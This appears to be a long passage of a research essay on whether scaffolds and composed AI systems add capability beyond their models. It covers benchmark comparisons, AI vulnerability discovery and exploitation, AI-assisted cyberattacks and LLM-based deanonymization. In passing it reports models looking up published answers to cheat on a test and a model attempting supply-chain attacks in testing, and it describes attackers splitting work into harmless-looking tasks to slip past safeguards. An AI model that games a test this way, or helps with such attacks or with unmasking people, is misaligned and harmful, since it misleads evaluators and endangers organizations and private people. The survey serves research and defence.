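| Asking for reasoning "step by step" | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

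Davidson and colleagues warn that their individual estimates are rough. They ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, so they could often say only that a small model with an addition had beaten some larger model without it. For two of the three scaffolds they looked at, they had too little data to make any estimate. They also estimated each gain at only one model size, although step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more.

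The unit can also mislead because an improvement may apply to only some tasks. A calculator might raise a model's arithmetic score as much as 20 times the training would, but it wouldn't improve the model's French, whereas the extra training would probably improve both. In the most extreme case, training a model on human examples and preferences had the same effect on following instructions as increasing its training by a factor of more than 3,900, but it had no benefit on many other language tests.

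Most of these additions involved training the model further. Of the measured gains, only those from the solved examples, the step-by-step prompt and the LATS agent came without changing the model. These three are the relevant ones for version 3 of the claim, which assumes that the models stay fixed. All three made the model much more expensive to run.

### Swapping models and scaffolds

The crossed experiments of 2026 directly measure how much the model and the system around it each contribute, in percentage points or tasks solved. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks each pairing of model and scaffold solved.

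| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The models' averages range from about 4 to 34 tasks, while the scaffolds' averages range only from about 18 to 22. The model accounts for roughly 88% of the variation in this table and the scaffold for 2%. The other 10% is a mixture of luck and interaction between model and scaffold, which can't be separated with only one scored run per task.

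That 10% still includes some large effects. Claude solved five more of the 63 tasks than GPT in OpenHands, which could easily be luck, but 19 fewer in PI, which is very unlikely to be. Li and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that much depended on how a scaffold reported failures. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can stall a run indefinitely. GPT set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 48 of Kimi's runs across three sets of tasks. In all 48, the model kept sending an edit without the text to insert.

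Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three programming scaffolds, running the same model-scaffold pairs more than once to account for luck. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long instructions and special tools for searching and editing files. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. Its fixed instructions take up 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code.

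The minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, did about as well as the more elaborate Claude Code. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the average difference between them across four models was 0.2 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered 13% of the outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of these tasks in every scaffold, while the small open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved between 10 and 15.

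The exceptions were limited to certain pairs of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points worse than the other two, probably in part because it doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Differences in cost were often larger than differences in success. Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode with GLM-5.3-Flash, without a detectable improvement in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) similarly found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, but success by at most 8 points.

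METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already reached a similar conclusion. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model succeeds at it about half the time. Critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by testing them in its own simple scaffolds, so *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a basic loop of actions and results. METR repeatedly resampled the results, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

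METR had a stake in this result, but it took some care to be fair to the commercial products. It checked the products' failed runs for technical faults and corrected the scores where it found any. It also tried giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the estimate. The comparison may still underestimate these products, since people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

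### How a scaffold can hold a model back

All of this concerns competent scaffolds, and a badly matched one can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software problems in a scaffold made for such work and 34% in a general one. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. Such gaps mostly show how much a poor scaffold can hold a model back, so they don't imply that further work on a good scaffold would bring similar gains.

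Researchers disagree about whether stronger models are less sensitive to their scaffolds. Yao and colleagues found that they are, after running ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was between 5 and 9.5 points for nine of the models, and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Choosing the best scaffold for each model, instead of one for all of them, hardly changed average scores on new tasks, but it raised the share of tasks completed perfectly by about 2.6 points.

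Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* but found the opposite on harder questions. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, working with files and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of three Claude models, scored 56% in a plain loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

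The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures shrinks it to 14 points. The plain loop also had different web tools from the other scaffolds. Finally, Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan is likely to help more when the model has had no chance to plan by itself.

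### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared, so an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes every level with just 26% more actions than a person scores only about 63%.

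The standard setup is deliberately sparse. Every model gets the same short instructions and no tools, and keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, later added an adapted setup that uses the memory features of each model's provider. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, a score it reached in the adapted setup. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

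| Model and date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Reading across the table, the setup is worth up to 37 points. Its effect on GPT-6 Astra was so large that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning switched off, and only 62.7% in the standard one at maximum effort, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The adapted runs were also cheaper. The setup even changes the ranking, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and loses to it in the other. (Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the 79%; the 97.7% is from ARC Prize's list, which does not label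 the setup but can't mean the standard one.)

In the table, the models' scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months without a better scaffold. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the starting score, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July result. Some of the rise could come from training on similar games, which the test's designers try to discount but can't rule out.

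The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness for the 99.9%. That seems too harsh on the model, because the adapted setup mostly lets it keep its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning, and summarizing old messages instead of deleting them, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

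OpenAI wanted a better score, but its explanation is convincing. Even with the two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with much the same settings, so the difference must come mainly from the model.

The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes hiring researchers to write scaffolds especially for the test, based on a few of the public games, and then testing those scaffolds on the rest. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize concludes that such scaffolds contain their designers' ideas about particular games and don't transfer to unfamiliar ones. That is probably right, but neither game is among the three that the paper names as targets, so it is unclear how familiar the designers were with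 the first one.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguishes help made for the test from general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is a sensible rule for a test of general intelligence, but a bank or a criminal doesn't need to follow it, because a scaffold that works on only one task is still useful to someone who has only that task.

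### The bitter lesson

If Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is right, most scaffolds will lose their value in time. Sutton describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Methods with built-in human knowledge do better at first, but their progress slows, and eventually a simpler method with far more computation overtakes them.

METR's comparisons and the success of mini-SWE-agent fit this prediction. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one programming scaffold. With the model held fixed, the releases brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled token use. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, or went back to a version from a year earlier, the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one.

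However, the lesson has little force against composed systems that improve by making more attempts and checking the answers. Sutton names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation. Making thousands of attempts and checking each one is a form of search, and so is AlphaGo's exploration of possible moves.

*AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people often invent a technique in a system first, and that developers then build it into a model. Scaffolds that become obsolete may therefore have been absorbed into the model. For example, AlphaGo Zero merged AlphaGo's policy and value networks into one. Users also found that models did better when told to reason step by step, which led to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. These are hand-picked successes, so they can't show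 how often system inventions end up in models. But step-by-step prompting is one of the three additions in Davidson and colleagues' survey that had left the model unchanged. In 2023 it improved performance as much as a ninefold increase in training would have, and users of reasoning models now get that benefit without asking for it.

Sutton and CSET can both be right. When a scaffold makes a model succeed, it shows that the model could already do each step and lacked only the organization. Developers can then train the next model to organize the work itself, for example on records of the scaffold's successful runs. The scaffold's advantage on that task was real, but it shrinks or disappears once the new model can do this.

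If so, results with a good scaffold suggest what later models will be able to do without it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games in July with its memory restored, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on harder games without that help. Such results are a less reliable guide when the scaffold contains the solution to one particular problem, as the Duke scaffold may have.

Some of what the surrounding system contributes can't move into the model. Training can't give a model this morning's e-mail or a company's private files. A proof checker is valuable because it is separate from the model whose work it checks. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had an internet connection and looked up the published solution on GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut the connection because looking up the answer was cheating on a test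 of programming ability, but the same access would help a programmer fix a broken website.

The crossed experiments weigh against version 3 of the claim but don't settle it. With the model fixed, replacing one good scaffold with another usually gains little, and someone who can't train a new model can't train the scaffold's lessons into one either. But these experiments compared finished products that run one or a few agents on each task. None tested how far a fixed model could get with thousands of agents, a much larger budget and a scaffold that keeps improving.

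For version 2, even a temporary advantage can be enough. If a scaffold lets an older or smaller model do something several months before a frontier model can do it unaided, anyone who can run the smaller model has that ability early. The dispute over whether small open-weight models can find the same software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos matters partly for this reason.

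## Can ordinary components find software flaws and carry out cyberattacks?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organizations. Within days, a security company reported that small models anyone can download could spot some of the same flaws. If a good enough system can use such models to find and exploit flaws, restricting one model will not keep that ability from attackers for long.

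A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

### Five kinds of work

Much of the argument about Mythos lumps together tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort separates them into five stages. The last column of the table adds a way to tell whether each stage has succeeded.

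| Stage | The work | How to tell whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Choosing which parts of a large program to examine | Only later, by what turns up |
| Detection | Spotting the flaw in a given piece of code | Expert review, or a test that makes the program crash |
| Triage | Separating real and serious flaws from false alarms | The same, with more effort |
| Patching | Fixing the flaw without breaking anything else | Software tests and the maintainers' approval |
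| Exploitation | Turning the flaw into a working attack | The attack works or it doesn't |

Defenders need the first four stages, while attackers need only one usable flaw and can go straight to exploitation if somebody has already published it. Exploitation is also a very good check, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the flaw isn't real, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

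Mythos itself worked as part of a composed system. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Anthropic's scaffold has the model rank files by how promising they look, runs many attempts in parallel, lets the model run the program to test its guesses, and uses a second pass to discard weak findings. The dispute is about whether a weaker model could replace Mythos in such a system.

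### AISLE's test of small models

Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws. Fort tested models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The code copied data from the network into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit, a classic mistake. Fort gave the models only the function that contained the flaw, told them that it handled data from the network, and pointed out which value an outsider could control. All eight models found the flaw in a single reply, without tools. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

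The other flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. It depends on a very large number wrapping round to a small one, as an old car's mileage counter does, and on several other conditions. The prompt gave the models a large hint by telling them to consider this wraparound, but only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, described the OpenBSD code as "robust".

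These results concern only detection. Fort chose the function for the models, so they did not have to scan for it. Fort acknowledges that the test did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish.

In early triage tests, most models could not reliably tell repaired code from flawed code. A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

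An alarm rate that high would make a scan useless, just as a lenient checker is useless when the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right ones. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a model that flags two-thirds of the sound functions raises 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because repaired functions look so much like the flawed ones that they are unusually hard to judge. But it would have to be far lower for anyone to be able to review the results.

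Fort concludes that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a competitor would find the system harder to copy than the model. AISLE benefits from that conclusion because it sells the system and buys the models. The first test also gave the conclusion little direct support, since the models ran without a system and a person had done the system's work in advance.

### Scanning a whole kernel

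The follow-up was a better test. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple program of about 1,700 lines. For every source file it does the following:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where data from outside enters.
2. A second call to the model looks for flaws, with the briefing and some examples of common mistakes in the prompt.
3. Further calls review each finding several times with sceptical instructions. They can search the rest of the code for evidence, and a last call decides whether to keep the finding.

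The model never runs any code or chooses where to look next. Most of the system's strength comes from checking everything.

Fort first tried the program on the full FreeBSD file, which has 1,653 lines. GPT-OSS-120b found the known flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS-20b in two, and Qwen3 32B in one. On the repaired file, six models avoided reporting that flaw in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b had been wrong about the repaired function in every run without the scaffold and was now right in every run. This is good evidence for version 1 of the claim, that composed systems outperform their parts, although the score ignores any false alarms about other parts of the file. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3 32B both missed the real flaw more often than before. The review may have made them too sceptical, but they also had far more code to read this time, which could have contributed.

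Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner used GPT-5.4-nano, a model that often couldn't even produce its answers in the requested format. After ten hours, the scan had produced hundreds of findings. Fort's team used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the program rated highest, and some were real flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as the Mythos flaw. Another, about 26 years old, went to the project's security team, which had not yet judged how serious it was.

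All of this, together with a scan of OpenBSD and the comparison of models, cost less than $100 in model fees. That figure excludes the time of the experts, who did the hardest part of the triage. The prompts were written to find memory errors in code written in the C programming language. Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He does not report that the scanner rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

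### When nobody points to the function

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, tested how much Fort's preparation had mattered. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the complete files containing the two flaws and simply asked each to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per file, and none of the 80 answers was fully correct. GPT-5.4 partly explained the FreeBSD flaw twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function seven times, but only after reporting something else. Most models did much better when Semgrep supplied just the function.

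Vidoc Security, another company in the same business, used two of those models and got very different results. It asked the model to divide each file into chunks (42 for the FreeBSD file), then started a separate agent on each chunk. In the table, "partly" means the model's main finding was in the right place and included some of the explanation.

| Setup | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
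|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep: whole file, one prompt | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 partly | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep: only the function | 8 of 8 partly | 8 of 8 partly | 1 of 8 fully, 7 partly | 8 of 8 partly |
| Vidoc: file in chunks, one agent each | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The two companies graded differently. For full marks on the FreeBSD flaw, Semgrep required the limit that made the overflow possible or its exact size, while Vidoc accepted the same root cause. But grading can't explain why Opus 4.6 went from always missing the OpenBSD flaw to always finding it. The most likely reason is that a model reading a whole file settles on the first suspicious thing it finds, while 42 agents each have to look at something different. An ordinary scaffold therefore did in software what Fort had done by hand. It didn't help GPT-5.4 with the OpenBSD flaw, so the choice of model still mattered.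 Both models had only partial success on two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

Both companies chose the file in advance, so they skipped most of the scanning. Vidoc says scanning costs under $30 per file. At $30 each, scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million, so a builder would still need a cheap way to choose which files to scan. Vidoc also doesn't count the false alarms from the other 41 chunks.

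Ordinary code analysis is one cheap way to choose what a model should examine. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* reports that models working alone can miss up to 90% of a web application's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. Conventional software can list the endpoints, so the model only has to check each one for flaws.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested such systems on 144 known flaws of one kind, a missing check that lets one user open another user's records. Mythos, running inside an Anthropic security product, found 20 (13.9%). GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, found 16.0% with a standard prompt, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. The best scaffolded system found 72.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's result varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds.

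This result reflects poorly on Mythos, but Semgrep lists several reasons for caution. Anthropic's product looks for many kinds of flaw besides this one, and Semgrep scored its findings differently from those of the other models. Semgrep also built one of the three scaffolds. Still, the wide variation fits the other evidence on scanning. In the crossed experiments on programming tasks, competent scaffolds performed about equally well, perhaps because a user who reports a bug has already said what to look for. A security scan starts without that information, so a scaffold that supplies it can make a large difference.

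### Building a working exploit

The small models did worst at exploitation, or at least nobody showed that they could do it. Fort asked seven of them how someone might attack the FreeBSD flaw, and they named sensible techniques. But a constraint made the real attack harder, and none of them proposed Mythos's way around it. Several suggested alternatives that Fort considered plausible but didn't test. Fort accepts that this is where Mythos "genuinely separates" from the rest. According to Anthropic, Mythos had also written a browser exploit that linked four vulnerabilities.

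*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured this stage on its own. It gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixed each one, so scanning and detection were already done. The benchmark counts 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line of code to running any command the attacker chooses. Software tests each step with random values so that a model can't pass by falsely claiming success. V8 is a hard target, and Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a full exploit for a flaw like these.

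In a plain scaffold, Mythos reached the final step on 18 of the 41 flaws. Eight publicly available models could usually make the engine crash, but only GPT-5.5 reached the final step, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own coding tool. The Decoder reported that with automatic encouragement to keep going, Mythos succeeded on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Epoch AI explains that general comparisons of the two models did not show this gap at first because many of the early tests were so easy that they could not distinguish the models.

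In the spring of 2026, exploiting hardened software seemed to depend almost entirely on the model, but by November that looked less certain. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) observed that agents running open-weight models tend to give up early. MiMo-V2.6-Pro stopped with budget left in more than nine runs in ten. It often wrote in its notes that the next step was impossible, yet in about one case in seven it later achieved a step it had ruled out.

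The remedy leaves the model unchanged. When an agent stops, the scaffold tells it to continue. If at least 4 of its last 20 replies were attempts to stop, the scaffold has the model summarize its work and restarts it from that summary. If the agent has concluded that something is impossible, the summary must describe it as not yet achieved. On the 21 flaws that Mythos had fully exploited, this raised the average share of the 16 steps that MiMo achieved over three runs combined from 32.4% to 67.0%. Continuing with ordinary summaries gave 53.3%.

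This put MiMo above GPT-5.5's 58.6%, though MiMo had up to 2,000 turns per run and GPT-5.5 had 300. A high average of partial steps also does not mean 21 working exploits, and extra turns helped less and less as the runs went on. Still, testing MiMo only in the original scaffold would have underestimated it by half. The result partly supports version 3, under which assembly keeps adding ability while the model stays fixed, but only up to a level that a stronger model had reached months before.

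Stronger models have gone further. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or published accounts of the older ones may have helped the model.

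*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a test by XBOW, a company that runs authorized attacks on clients' websites. To pass, a system must find a flaw and demonstrate a way to exploit it within 80 actions. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Mythos in XBOW's system cut the number of missed flaws by 42%, or by 55% when both models could read the site's source code. The scaffold stayed the same, so this large improvement came from the model.

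Ziegler also reports an ablation in which removing access to the live website hurt performance more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Live access lets a system check its ideas by trying them. Without it, Mythos, the strongest code reader of the time, lost less than the other models but still did much worse. Ziegler calls a model "a brain without a body". XBOW has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the system that lets a model act, but the ablation supports it. A cheaper model with more time could also match Mythos's accuracy for less money.

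### Firefox, curl and the backlog of fixes

Tests with known flaws can't measure how many unknown ones a system will find. Mozilla gave one of the largest figures for unknown flaws. Its post, quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, says version 150 of its Firefox browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Mozilla's engineers added that they had found no category of flaw that people can detect and Mythos can't.

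Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had the opposite experience with Mythos. It found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, and Stenberg called the publicity around the model a marketing stunt. Other AI scanners, including AISLE's, had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl, so the easier ones were gone. Curl is also far smaller and simpler than a browser. Neither case compares models on equal terms. The Firefox case shows that a strong model in a suitable system can clear out many flaws at once, and the curl case suggests that weaker systems had already done much of that work on a small, well-maintained program.

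Finding flaws faster makes patching the harder step, and Anthropic describes the human capacity to triage, report and fix flaws as the bottleneck. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026. Every patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and some system owners take weeks to install it. ExploitBench measures the skill attackers need to exploit a flaw before the patch is installed.

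### Attacks on real organizations

Criminals have not needed any of the harder stages. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about AI-assisted attacks. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use scaffolds that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences, and connect them to cheap open models or, through illegal resellers, to commercial ones. The most prominent scaffold was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

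Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the tools the agents ran gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agency attributes the rise to speed, low cost, thorough searching and quick learning from failed attempts. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten password key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers access they could use later.

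This is the clearest evidence so far for version 2 of the claim, that systems assembled from widely available parts can already have serious effects. An attacker who tries old weaknesses on thousands of organizations needs no zero-days or advanced exploits. Each attempt needs only a small chance of success, as in the arithmetic of repeated attempts, and a successful login serves as the checker. Because the attacks use old weaknesses, ordinary defences work against them. According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily, though future scaffolds may be stealthier.

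In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that used similar parts, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers ran Claude Code against about 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few key decisions in each operation. The attackers mostly used open-source security programs, not custom malware, and split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

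That campaign used a model running on Anthropic's servers, so the company could notice it and close the accounts. Within about a year, at least for attacks on familiar weaknesses, downloadable models had become good enough to replace the hosted model, the only part of such a system that a company could withdraw.

### What a stronger model adds

A week after its warning about old weaknesses, the NCSC warned about the newest models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended security practices. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help on every run that finished. The figures in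 the table are AISI's, as reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three models came out between July and November 2026, so it took a few months of model development to go from failing every time to succeeding every time. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before. A strong model can thus make some of the ordinary components that someone would have to supply to a weaker one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on tasks against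 real, current products without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists the main differences between Zero Energy and real networks, which could make a real attack harder or easier. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. The NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company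 networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach a similar level during 2027. Waiting for a better open model has so far been a more reliable way for attackers to gain the harder skills than adding components to an old one. Once they can download such a model, they can connect it to the scaffolds and tools they already use and remove any safeguards. The NCSC therefore tells organizations to disconnect whatever systems they can from the internet and to patch the rest within hours.

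## Can search tools and public data be combined to identify people at scale?

Identifying an unnamed person takes less technical skill than breaking into a computer. The clues are often public, and the time it took to collect and compare them used to protect people.

### Why harmless facts identify people

A fact that thousands of people share gives away little about any of them, but every further fact shrinks the group. Suppose that 10,000 people live in one ZIP code and that their birth dates fall evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that a given resident shares theirs with nobody else is

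(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 84%

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. In another study, four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records (both cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Removing the name from a record therefore gives little protection if someone has another record that includes both the same facts and the name.

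Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the customer ratings that Netflix had published without names to signed reviews on the film site IMDb. Their method needed data arranged in columns, such as film, score and date. Most of what people reveal about themselves is in sentences and photographs, and until recently a person had to pick out the facts. A language model now does this. According to Lermen and colleagues, it uses the same clues as a skilled investigator, so the main change is in cost. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

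Models can also match records to people better than older algorithms do. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents very sparse Netflix records. The agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older algorithm. In another test, agents linked records to individuals even when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

### I-XRAY

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined ordinary components to make glasses that identify strangers. Their system, I-XRAY, took four days to build, according to Context. PetaPixel's *These Meta Smart Glasses Reveal a Person's Private Details* (2024) describes how Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to Instagram, where a program detected faces. PimEyes, a commercial face search service, found web pages with other pictures of the same face. A language model extracted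 a name and personal details from those pages, public databases supplied an address and phone number, and a phone app displayed the results.

The students tried the system on people who didn't know about it. WBUR (2025) reports that as Kashif Hoda was boarding a train, a young man claimed to recognize him and mentioned Hoda's work. Hoda learned the explanation a month later from a viral video. Henkel and Kremer (2024) describe Ardayfio greeting a woman by name and suggesting they had met through a local charity. She agreed that they had. His question also checked the match, because she would probably have looked puzzled if it were wrong. But the video shows only successes, so it can't be used to tell how often the system failed.

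In 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, Nguyen said they would not release the code. They instead published advice on getting out of the databases, according to Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. Withholding the code was responsible, but it did little to stop anyone else from buying the same parts and connecting them in a few days. The hardest component to replace was probably the index of faces, which another company had already built.

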